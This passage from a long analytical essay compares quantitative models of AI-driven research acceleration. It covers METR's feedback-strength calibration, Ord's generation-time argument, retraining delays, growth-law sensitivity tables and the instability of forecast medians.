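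The product of the three terms is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. By the 1/(1 − s) formula, feedback of 0.56 would still eventually make algorithms improve 2.3 times as fast as the outside inputs alone could.

In a METR note, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the link from capability to research progress the most uncertain, and do not rule out a substantial acceleration.

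### Changing the inputs

Putting other plausible numbers into the same formula tests the verdict. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, and research effort still triples, the returns to research rise to 2.1 (ln 10/ln 3) and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. A fourfold uplift now exceeds the threshold, but a twofold uplift, at about 4% per point, is still below it.

The next table extends this arithmetic, which is not in the paper, to a case where research effort grows fivefold a year. The last two columns show the strength of the loop, and progress accelerates where it is above 1:

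| Algorithms improve each year | Research effort grows each year | Threshold per point | Strength with twofold uplift | Strength with fourfold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 10 times | 5 times | 11% | 0.40 | 0.81 |

Only one combination exceeds 1, and it pairs the highest estimate of algorithmic progress with a survey answer that is probably too high.

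Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that fourfold is an overestimate. Staff judged their own productivity, which people do poorly. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A study by Becker and colleagues a year earlier found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. The fourfold answer also comes from the system card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it does not match the 16-point difference exactly.

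Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research, which also needs computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, quadrupling its output raises total effort by only 59%, or 3% per index point. The strength of the loop is then 0.19 with the paper's other inputs, and 0.39 even if algorithms improve tenfold a year.

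Counting greater capability as extra copies of a weaker AI also gives a low estimate of the missing term. Older estimates of the trade-off between training a better model and running more copies imply that one index point is worth about 15% to 30% more copies. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI gives the rise in research effort. If that share were 10%, an invented figure, a point would add 1.5% to 3%. For a point to add 15%, the share would have to be at least half. No company has published the share, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares spent on staff and experiments.

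Trends in the same evidence suggest the opposite. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of cases, up from 50% for models from 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but the upward trend is fairly clear.

The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the most recent point may have added more. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the contribution of each point rose linearly from zero in February 2025, an average of 9% would mean that the latest point added 17%, which is above the threshold. The calibration shows, at most, that progress was not self-sustaining over the period as a whole.

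### How fast is research effort growing?

The returns to research are no easier to establish than the uplift, because they depend on how fast research effort has grown. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. If the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year and labour accounts for a third of spending, the threshold changes only from 14% to 16% as annual staff growth rises from twofold to threefold.

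The computing power that companies use to run AI on their own research could change the result much more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because they do not know how much of total spending it represents. If it averaged 5% of spending over those six months and grew 100-fold, while everything else grew threefold a year, total effort was growing about 4.5-fold a year, which would raise the threshold from 15% to 21%.

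This also weakens the case for a threshold of 7%. That figure combines a recent estimate of algorithmic progress with effort growth from before coding agents were in heavy use. If algorithms have been improving faster because companies put more AI labour into them, the returns to research may not have risen at all. Dividing one growth rate by the other also gives the correct returns only while algorithms improve at a steady percentage rate, so the method would be least reliable during an acceleration, when the answer would matter most.

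The figure of 6.5 also has problems. If algorithms improve mainly at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, better algorithms may be useful only with more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, improving the algorithms further doesn't raise capability. More hopefully, they also suggest that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because their computers kept getting larger. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might look for different ones.

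### Money as part of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues hold spending fixed in their calibration, whereas in the model of Davidson and colleagues extra output pays for more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory and point out that it can run through the revenue of a single AI company. They leave it out of the calibration for simplicity and because they expect larger economic loops to be slower.

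Their paper does not include an estimate of this loop's possible strength, but its figures allow one. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which together with a threefold improvement in algorithms implies a gain of 16 to 18 index points a year. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which works out to a rise of about 7% per index point. If better models caused all of that rise, and training compute grew in proportion to revenue, the loop would have a strength of 0.07 × 6.5, or about 0.45. Adding the 0.56 for research brings the total to about 1.

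That estimate is generous. Some revenue comes from customers who are only now adopting older AI, and investors provide most of the money that AI companies spend. A company's revenue also cannot triple every year once the company is a sizeable part of the economy. Even so, the estimate makes the gap between 9% and 15% a weak reason for confidence, because research and money together could accelerate progress even if research alone remained below the threshold. That acceleration would depend on investment continuing to grow.

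### Acceleration that stays narrow

An acceleration in AI research might also fail to spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in other work. Narrow capabilities alone are enough to keep the loop going. AI could keep getting better at making training code run faster, a task with a clear score, while remaining mediocre at jobs whose results are hard to check.

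They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably extend to mathematics, programming and other fields where a computer can check the answers. Little of this has reached ordinary firms so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. This fits Jones's argument about weak links, but one would also expect it early on if adoption were slow.

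Narrow progress could spread if it led to a discovery with wide uses. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, finds a way to learn new skills from very little data. An intelligence explosion confined to algorithms might then become general quite suddenly, and forecasters could not use the calibration to predict when.

AI research has weak links of its own. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, total efficiency would only double. The result would be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which the condition holds only temporarily. A process already running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can also improve by at most a factor of two.

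A METR experiment suggests that such limits may come quickly. Cunningham and other colleagues had AI agents try to make NanoGPT, a small language model, train faster. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Improvements made by people cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The experiment covered only one task, and the agents' results came from a single run, but it gives a reason to expect that simply running more AI on a research problem will bring less than the uplift figures suggest.

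### From a threshold to a date

Neither the 9% nor the 15% is a date. To get one, a forecaster would need to know how the contribution of each index point to research effort is changing, and how many points AI gains in a year. No one has measured the first of these more than roughly. The next table shows what a date would look like if the contribution had risen in a straight line from zero in February 2025 and continued to do so, with AI gaining 16 points a year and the threshold staying at 15%. The waits are illustrations and count from the release of Opus 4.8:

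| Assumed uplift by Opus 4.8 | Average per point | Latest point | Wait until the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, for all research effort | 9% | 17% | already passed |
| Twofold, for all research effort | 4% | 9% | 9 months |
| Fourfold, for labour only (a third of effort) | 3% | 6% | 20 months |
| Twofold, for labour only | 1.4% | 3% | just over 4 years |

Whether the four cases reach the threshold depends as much on the straight line as on the starting figures. If each point kept adding only the average amount it has added so far, none of them would ever reach it. If bottlenecks became more severe, the contribution could even fall.

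Better data would narrow this range. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomised trials of how much extra research people get done with a more capable AI, repeated as models improve. They also ask AI companies to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI for research. Repeating the same measurement on three or four successive models would show whether the contribution per point was rising, and roughly when it would reach the threshold.

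Reaching the threshold would only start the acceleration. Only one combination of inputs gives a strength above 1. It assumes that algorithms improve tenfold a year, and its strength is 1.18. If the terms stayed constant, a singularity would follow in 2.4 years with a β of 1, but in almost ten years with the β of 0.25 that Davidson and Houlden used.

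## The time each round of improvement takes

The waits calculated so far assume that every small improvement in AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to build the improved AI and put it to work before it can speed up research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. He argues that it makes a singularity much harder to reach, although progress could still accelerate enormously.

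### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Under the growth law, growth that keeps accelerating always ends in a singularity, because a p above 1 produces both. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. Take this one instead, where log is the natural logarithm:

dA/dt = kA log A

The percentage growth rate is k log A, which rises without limit as A rises, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But squaring A always takes the same time. If A goes from 100 to 10,000 in one year, it reaches 100 million in the next and 10^16 in the year after that. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many squarings, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time.

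The table compares three curves that all start growing at 100% a year. In the two that accelerate, a 1% rise in A at first makes progress 1.1% faster. For A log A, the percentage speed-up from a 1% rise in A is 1 + 1/log A, which is 1.1 when A is about 22,000 and falls towards 1 as A grows.

| Years | Exponential growth | A log A | Growth law with p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 times | 2.86 times | 2.87 times |
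| 2 | 7.4 times | 9.2 times | 9.3 times |
| 5 | 148 times | 657 times | 1,024 times |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 210,000 times | 9.8 million times |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 29 million times | infinite |

Growth of this kind is possible if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total, for example because researchers learn a little from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred the formula in a 2003 debate because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord considers the range of such formulas narrow. Raising log A to any power above 1 leads to a singularity again, and growth could easily fall below this range if researchers duplicate work or ideas become harder to find. The range is much wider when progress comes in rounds.

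### Progress in rounds

Let A_n be the level of AI after n rounds, and let f(A_n) be the amount that the next round adds:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Suppose each round adds A² to the current level, A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million, and after ten rounds it has 209 digits. The continuous version of this rule is the growth law with p = 2, which reaches infinity in the time the first round takes to raise A from 1 to 2.

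The version with rounds never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. So even very large improvements per round can't produce a singularity if every round takes the same time, or if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

Continuous equations work well when the rounds are very short. Ord gives the example of the howl when a microphone picks up sound from its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, too short to matter for most purposes. But a round of AI development can take months or years.

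A singularity is possible only if the generation times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. The table shows two ways in which they could shrink:

| Rounds completed | Total time if round n takes 1/n years | Total time if round n takes 1/2^n years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 0.999 years |
| 1,000 | 7.5 years | just under 1 year |
| 1 million | 14.4 years | just under 1 year |
| Infinitely many | infinite | 1 year |

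If the nth round takes 1/n years, the thousandth takes less than nine hours, but the total time still grows without limit. If the nth round takes 1/2^n years, each round takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's series, and infinitely many rounds fit into one year.

The other condition is that A must grow without limit over those infinitely many rounds. The gains can be tiny and even shrink each round, as long as their sum is unbounded. Ord proves that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient, and that exceeding one by far can't make up for narrowly missing the other.

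He illustrates this with two extreme cases. In one, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, or just over two years, but the model never reaches a singularity. In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This model does reach a singularity, but if A starts at zero, it is only about 516 after 100 years and goes to infinity seven months later. The first case would be far more dramatic for anyone making plans. Knowing whether a model has a singularity therefore does little to help predict how fast growth will be over the next few decades.

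A shrinking doubling time doesn't satisfy the condition on generation times either. If every round takes six months and successive rounds bring one, two, four and eight doublings, the average doubling time falls from six months to about three weeks, but the rounds are no shorter. The accelerating version of the time-horizon forecast, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, therefore reaches infinity only if the generation time also falls towards zero. METR's measurements show how quickly horizons double, not how long each round of AI development takes.

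### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round takes can get arbitrarily close to zero. He describes a plausible sequence in which AI first improves exponentially at the pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over the work, rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. When rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and eventually levels off.

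For an example with numbers, suppose that each round doubles A, that the first takes 12 months and that each later round takes 20% less time. If nothing stopped the rounds from shrinking, there would be a singularity after 60 months. The next table shows what happens instead if the rounds have a minimum length:

| Shortest possible round | When rounds stop shrinking | Total gain by month 60 |
|---|---|---|
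| 3 months | month 47 | 2,000 times |
| 1 month | month 56 | 66,000 times |
| 1 week | month 59 | 4 million times |
| 1 day | a few days before month 60 | 2 billion times |
| No minimum | never | infinite |

The singularity date is still a useful estimate of when growth reaches its top speed, which happens at most about a year earlier. But it doesn't indicate what that speed will be. After month 60, A doubles every three months in the first row and every day in the fourth.

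The return to exponential growth depends on the assumption that each round adds the same percentage. If a growing workforce of AI researchers achieved more in each round, percentage growth would keep rising even with rounds of fixed length. If ideas became harder to find faster than the workforce grew, percentage growth would fall. Ord calls the constant percentage quite plausible but does not estimate it, so the sequence is better supported as a possible growth pattern than as a forecast.

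It is also unclear where growth would level off. The type of chip or algorithm in use could set the limit, as could training data that lacks skills people rarely write down. An intelligence explosion could therefore end well below the highest level of intelligence possible.

### Why rounds have a minimum length

The loops through which AI could improve AI range from seconds to decades. Ord roughly estimates seconds for rewriting the instructions and tools around a model, months for a better main training run, and decades for replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips. The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. A model that repeatedly redesigned its own tools would probably run out of useful changes unless the model itself improved. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* ranks the loops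 in a similar order, with software the fastest and chip production the slowest because it requires new factories.

Adding researchers or chips can't always shorten a round. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but shortening each run takes a technical advance such as faster chips. His example is a robot factory, which could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many of today's engineers joined the team. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

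The standard models leave out the time each round of improvement takes. They allow for researchers duplicating one another's work, but still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell proposes that useful research effort also depends on "parallelization technology", meaning the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. If these tools improve as fast as research effort grows, the usual conclusions hold. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only at an ordinary exponential rate, automating research may raise the growth rate once rather than indefinitely.

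An r above 1 would then no longer be enough for an explosion. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain, but almost no one has studied how fast coordination could keep improving after that. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

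Retraining is the most obvious delay for a software-only explosion. Eth and Davidson considered AI that makes each successor a little faster to train, which would shorten the rounds, but they did not claim this could continue forever. Davidson tried to estimate the delay in a rough research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch*, which Forethought published in 2025. He found that if training runs initially last 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long, and it lasts more than ten months except under very extreme assumptions. If they initially last 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long and lasts more than seven months.

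Davidson also did a simpler theoretical calculation, which gave a smaller delay because it assumed that companies would gradually shorten training runs as the explosion approached. The runs would then already be very short when it began. The size of the delay therefore depends on how long training runs are when AI takes over the research, and the figures of 100 and 30 days are assumptions. Ord recommends requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

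Retraining also makes the median case of the software-only model harder to believe. In that case, software soon doubles every 11 days, so about nine doublings would fit into a single 100-day training run. To keep that pace, a company would have to get all nine doublings from one run, get most of its improvements from changes that don't need a new run, or make its runs much shorter. Better algorithms can shorten a run, but only if the company doesn't use the same gain to train a more capable model.

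*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also finds that delay limits the speed of an explosion, without deciding whether one occurs. In its model, the fastest rate at which feedback can amplify a small extra gain in capability is

ln R / τ

where R is the strength of the feedback and τ is the length of the development cycle. This means that the extra gain grows by at most a factor of R per cycle, however fast the research goes. Take R = 1.18, the highest value in the calibration of the previous section. With the half-year cycle that the paper assumes, an extra gain could grow by at most 39% a year. With a one-month cycle it could grow sevenfold.

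Progress can still be fast when cycles are long, because a single cycle can bring a very large change. In one of the paper's scenarios, each cycle still takes half a year, but the transition from general AI to superintelligence takes less than that, compared with 72 years when AI gives no help. The scenario is an illustration that assumes a very strong feedback effect and arbitrarily places general AI and superintelligence at 50% and 80% of the way to an assumed ceiling. Ord adds that many of the dangers would remain if research went ten times faster without a singularity. A development cycle that now takes six months would then take 18 days.

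### Why measurements can't settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues test for self-sustaining acceleration by asking whether a 1% improvement currently leads to more than 1% of further improvement. Ord objects that no such test can establish or rule out a later singularity, because a singularity depends on the whole future relationship between AI's level and its rate of progress.

The first table in this section shows why a response above 1 isn't enough to establish that growth would reach infinity in a finite time. The A log A curve and the growth law with p = 1.1 both start with a response of 1.1, and after a year their levels differ by only 0.2%. Yet the growth law reaches infinity after ten years, and the A log A curve never does. After two years the response on the A log A curve has fallen to 1.08, but existing measures of AI are probably too rough to distinguish that from 1.1.

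A result below 1 doesn't rule out a singularity either. Suppose A starts at 1 and its yearly increase is √A + A²/10,000. At first the squared term is negligible, and a 1% rise in A makes progress only about 0.5% faster. Growth falls from 100% a year to about 9% over 29 years, but then the squared term makes it rise again, and A goes to infinity in year 50. Something similar could happen if AI research had weak returns until AI could do all of it.

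Even a steady rise in the growth rate is not enough to make a measure infinite by a particular date. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would be about 310 times as high after a year and about 81 million times as high after two, but it would be finite at every date.

This is a serious problem for dating a singularity. It matters less for forecasting the next year or two, because the two accelerating curves in the first table are almost identical over that period. Ord treats a result above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. He suggests also looking at whether the result is rising or falling, and at how far and how quickly companies could shorten their generation times.

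Another problem is that the shape of a progress curve can depend on the scale used to measure progress, as with chess ratings. Changing the scale usually doesn't create or remove a singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm. But this holds only if both measures can rise without limit.

The mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure, can go to infinity while reliability only reaches 100%. Suppose that an AI system fails ten times in every 100 hours of work, and that the number falls by one each year:

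| Year | Failures per 100 hours | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 hours |
| 5 | 5 | 20 hours |
| 9 | 1 | 100 hours |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 1,000 hours |
| 10 | 0 | infinite |

The last column follows the growth law exactly, with p = 2, even though failures fall by the same number every year. A forecaster who saw only that column would correctly predict that it goes to infinity in year 10, but would be wrong to expect an intelligence explosion.

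Ord compares this to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the black hole's outer boundary. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came only from the choice of coordinates. METR's time horizon is somewhat like the mean time between failures, so it too could become infinite without making AI any faster at building its successor.

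## How the dates move when the gap and the growth law change

Sandberg suggests that a growth model's predictions may be less useful than what it shows about how different assumptions change the outcome. The models covered so far differ in nearly every assumption:

| Model | Starting point | Target | Unit of the gap | Growth law | Date or duration | What moves the result most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
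| Solomonoff, 1985 | 10,000 human-level machines cost $100 million | Computer-science community 100 times as large | Size of the community | p near 2 once the community is large | 11 years, counted from 2025 | When machines reach human ability |
| Moravec, 1999 | Computers contribute 10% as much as people | Infinite computer speed | Speed | p near 2 once computers do most of the work | 7 years | How knowledge turns into speed |
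| Hanson, 2000 | Industrial economy | A faster growth mode | Growth in output | Series of exponentials | 2067 to 2120 | How long each mode lasts |
| Roodman, 2020 | World output in 2019 | Infinite output | Dollars | p = 1.55, with random shocks | 2047 | Whether growth starts accelerating again |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks | All cognitive tasks | Effective compute | r above 1, falling towards zero | 2.9 years; target reached in 2043 | Compute needed for full automation |
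| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI that can replace every AI researcher | Three years of progress in one | Years of recent progress | p = 1.05 at first, then falling | About a 60% chance | Initial jump in research speed |
| AI Futures Model, April 2026 | AI of 2026 | Automated coder | Time horizon | Doublings that may get shorter | Mid-2028 or mid-2030 | Whether doublings get shorter |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | AI does all software research and 5% of other tasks | Singularity | Share of tasks | Linked power laws | Within 6 years | Whether tasks are complements |
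| Jones and Tonetti, 2026 | US economy | Infinite income | Tasks left to automate | Weak links | About 2060 in the fastest case | Pace of automation |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | AI of 2026 | Self-sustaining acceleration | Research effort added per index point | Feedback strength above 1 | No date | How much AI adds to research |
| Ord, 2026 | Any level of AI | Singularity | Rounds of improvement | Any gain per round | No date | Shortest possible round |

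Hanson, Roodman, Jones and Tonetti, Davidson and the AI Futures forecasters give calendar dates. Moravec, and Davidson and colleagues, give durations that start when AI reaches a stated level. Solomonoff's 2036 is really a duration too, because he added 11 years to a starting date based only on the price of hardware.

Few of these results refer to the same event. Roodman's 2047 and Jones and Tonetti's 2060 can be compared, since both are dates when the modeled economy goes to infinity. Davidson's 2043 is a date for full automation. The closest AI Futures milestone is TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures automated coder only has to replace the programmers at one company, so its dates shouldn't be compared with Davidson's. The wording of the target can also move the date by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines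 that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations.

Some of the disagreement also comes from old data. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote that computing power and algorithms had both improved faster than Davidson had expected. They reported that Davidson's equations give a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s when run with newer figures. The new inputs alone made his date earlier by a decade or more. GATE, Epoch AI's related model, gives 2034.

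### How long a finite gap takes to cross

A forecaster interested in a particular capability needs to know when AI will reach a finite level, not when a curve goes to infinity. The integral for the singularity date also gives this wait if it stops at the finite level. Under the growth law dA/dt = kA^p, with A starting at 1, the time needed to multiply A by a factor of G is

T = ∫ dA/(kA^p), from A = 1 to A = G, which equals (1 − G^(1−p))/((p − 1)k)

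When p is exactly 1, the integral is ln G/k. The table gives the results in years for k = 1 per year, so A starts out growing at 100% a year in every row:

| Growth exponent p | 10-fold gain | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | 100-million-fold | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 18 | 198 | 20,000 | never |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 15.1 | 53 | never |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 18.4 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 10 |
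| 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If growth is slowing, the date depends mostly on the size of the gap. At p = 0.9, changing the estimate of the gap from 100-fold to 100-million-fold adds 47 years. At p = 1.5, the same change adds only ten weeks, and the starting growth rate matters much more than the gap. Halving k doubles every number in the table, and at p = 1.5 this adds about two years.

Widening a gap adds time at the end, so the delay depends on how fast A is growing by then. When A starts out growing 100% a year, its growth rate after a 10,000-fold gain is 40% a year for p = 0.9, 250% for p = 1.1, and 10,000% for p = 1.5.

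Arguments about how far AI still has to go therefore matter most to people who expect progress to slow down. Someone who expects strong acceleration would learn more from a better measurement of how fast AI is improving now. The growth law makes less difference for a tenfold gain, where the wait is between 2.1 and 2.6 years for any p between 0.9 and 1.1.

A simple forecast of AI revenue shows how the formula produces a calendar date. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, and extended the trend to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. Exponential growth (p = 1) closes that 5,000-fold gap in 6.0 years, at the end of 2031. Lowering the target to $10 trillion brings the date forward by 1.6 years. With the original target, a p of 0.9 delays the date to about mid-2035, and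 a p of 1.1 brings it forward to early 2030. Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave this method some weight but trusted it less than their main model, partly because every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off.

A gap from one model can be combined with a growth exponent from another only if both use the same unit. Suppose one forecaster measures AI by A and another by A². A 10,000-fold gap in A is a 100-million-fold gap in A². But if p is 1.1 and k is 1 for A, then p is 1.05 and k is 2 for A², so both forecasters get a wait of 6.0 years. Davidson's gap of 10,000 is in effective compute, so it would be a mistake to use it with Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 1.05, which applies to the level of software.

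AI can also cross a narrow gap quickly without accelerating. Sandberg formalizes an argument by Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence starts far below the human level and rises by the same amount each year. If people barely notice differences between systems below that level, progress seems slow until AI suddenly passes through the human range. For example, if AI took 50 years to reach the bottom of that range, and the range was a tenth as wide as the distance already covered, AI would pass the most intelligent people five years later.

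### What the models assume

The models that include AI all assume that its labour can eventually replace human labour in at least some research tasks. They also extrapolate far beyond the data. Davidson extrapolates from training runs of about 10^24 operations to 10^36, and the AI Futures forecasters extrapolate from time horizons of hours to years. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because their shared assumptions could make them all wrong in the same direction.

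Davidson and Houlden hold the supply of chips fixed, whereas the company in the AI Futures Model keeps buying more chips. This is one of the largest differences between the two models.

Growth in outside inputs can be added to the formula. Suppose that new chips make research faster by a steady percentage each year, at a continuous rate of g, on top of any feedback from A. If crossing a gap takes T years with fixed chips, it now takes

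ln(1 + gT)/g

With g = 0.3, outside inputs make research 35% faster each year. In Davidson and Houlden's equation with median values, a stock of chips growing 65% a year would have this effect if the company used the chips both for experiments and to run more AI researchers. A 10,000-fold gain then takes:

| Growth exponent p | Fixed chips | Growing chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 198 years | 13.7 years |
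| 0.9 | 15.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 1 | 9.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 1.1 | 6.0 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.5 | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |

A growing supply of chips shortens the slow cases by far the most, cutting the longest wait from 100 times the shortest to less than nine times. This helps explain why the AI Futures Model gives less probability to very slow takeoffs than the 2025 forecast, which held computing power fixed. It also means that progress can accelerate for years even if p is slightly below 1, provided that funding for chips continues.

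At p = 1, growth is exponential if computing resources are fixed, and an exponential of an exponential if they grow exponentially. Kurzweil's model has the second form and assumes that computing resources grow independently of knowledge. Sandberg objects that it is unclear why knowledge wouldn't also increase those resources. If it did, the equations would lead to a singularity.

The models also differ on whether AI adds more researchers or better ones. Davidson and Houlden measure gains in capability as extra copies. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think that unit is unnatural, and they model research taste separately because they expect it to be the main cause of any software-only explosion. A shortage of experiments slows progress less in a model based on taste.

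Bottlenecks and delays change the growth law partway across the gap. To illustrate a bottleneck, suppose that p is 1.1 for the first 100-fold gain and then falls to 0.9. For a delay, suppose that p is 1.5 but A can never double in less than 25 days, so growth eventually becomes exponential. The waits in years are:

| Growth law | 100-fold gain | 10,000-fold | 100-million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1.1 throughout | 3.7 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
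| p = 1.1, then 0.9 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 22.5 |
| p = 1.5 throughout | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| p = 1.5 until the growth limit | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

In both cases the size of the gap matters again. Under strong acceleration, a forecaster can ignore it only if nothing slows growth before AI reaches the target. The bottleneck case is more worrying for anyone extrapolating a trend, because its first 3.7 years are identical to those of the case where growth keeps accelerating.

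### Why a median hides so much

Most of these forecasts include a median, the date by which AI has a 50% chance of reaching the target. The median can be a poor summary when p may be above or below 1.

Davidson and Houlden's inputs show why. Their range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with equal probability for equal percentage changes. Suppose that r stays constant instead of falling, that the effect of adding AI labour has their median value of 0.3, and that software starts out growing at 100% a year. The growth exponent p is then 1.3 − 0.3/r, which is 0.55 at the bottom of the range for r, 1.05 at the median and 1.22 at the top.

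The median wait for a singularity is 20 years, but a wait close to that is unlikely. There is a 40% chance of a singularity within ten years, a 42% chance that it never comes, and only a 6% chance that it comes after 15 to 30 years.

It is also unstable. The next table moves the whole range for r up by 20% or down by 10% or 20%, changes far smaller than the disagreement between published estimates of r:

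| Range for r | Median wait for a singularity | Chance within 10 years | Chance of never | Median wait for a 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 4.32 | 11 years | 48% | 33% | 6.2 years |
| 0.4 to 3.6 | 20 years | 40% | 42% | 7.4 years |
| 0.36 to 3.24 | 45 years | 35% | 46% | 8.3 years |
| 0.32 to 2.88 | never | 30% | 52% | 9.8 years |

From the second row to the last, the median time to a singularity goes from 20 years to never, but the chance of one within ten years falls only from 40% to 30%. Two forecasters who published these medians could appear to disagree completely while giving similar advice about the next decade. I think they would do better to start with the probability of reaching the target by each of several dates.

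Choosing a finite target also makes the dates move less. The median wait for a 10,000-fold gain rises by only about a third between the same two rows. But the waits still have a long tail. With the original range for r, the fastest tenth of cases take less than 4.3 years and the slowest tenth take more than 50.

All these waits would be much shorter if AI greatly sped up research at the start. With software growing at 2,200% a year, as in the median case of the software-only model, the 7.4-year wait falls to four months and the 50-year wait to just over two years. Uncertainty about the starting growth rate therefore widens the range further.

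Published forecasts have the same lopsided shape. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for an automated coder was in 2032, with a 10th percentile in 2027 and a 90th percentile in 2085. The early dates can't be much earlier because the present is so close, but unforeseen obstacles can delay the late ones by decades.

A simulation's range of results can also be too narrow if the modeller's input ranges are too narrow. In an online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, one of them agreed that their range for software's distance from its limits should have been much wider. A wider range would put more probability on very large explosions, even with the same median.

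Adding medians causes another problem for any forecast that combines a date for one milestone with the time from there to the next. Suppose reaching full automation of AI research takes 1, 3 or 10 years with equal probability, and the step from there to superintelligence also takes 1, 3 or 10 years with equal probability. Each stage has a median of 3 years. But if the stages are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 4, 4, 6, 11, 11, 13, 13 and 20 years, so the median total is 11 years, not the 6 years you get by adding the two medians.

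If a fast first stage always meant a fast second one, the only totals would be 2, 6 and 20 years, and the median would be 6 after all. So the combined date depends on whether the stages tend to be fast or slow together. In the AI Futures Model they do. In 17% of all its simulations, improvements in research taste shorten each doubling of AI's speed-up by at least as much as in the AI 2027 forecast. The share is 35% among simulations where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right. He thinks the last stage could be extremely fast even if AI takes a long time to automate research, because companies will have built up vast amounts of computing power by then.

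## Are the dates too early or too late?

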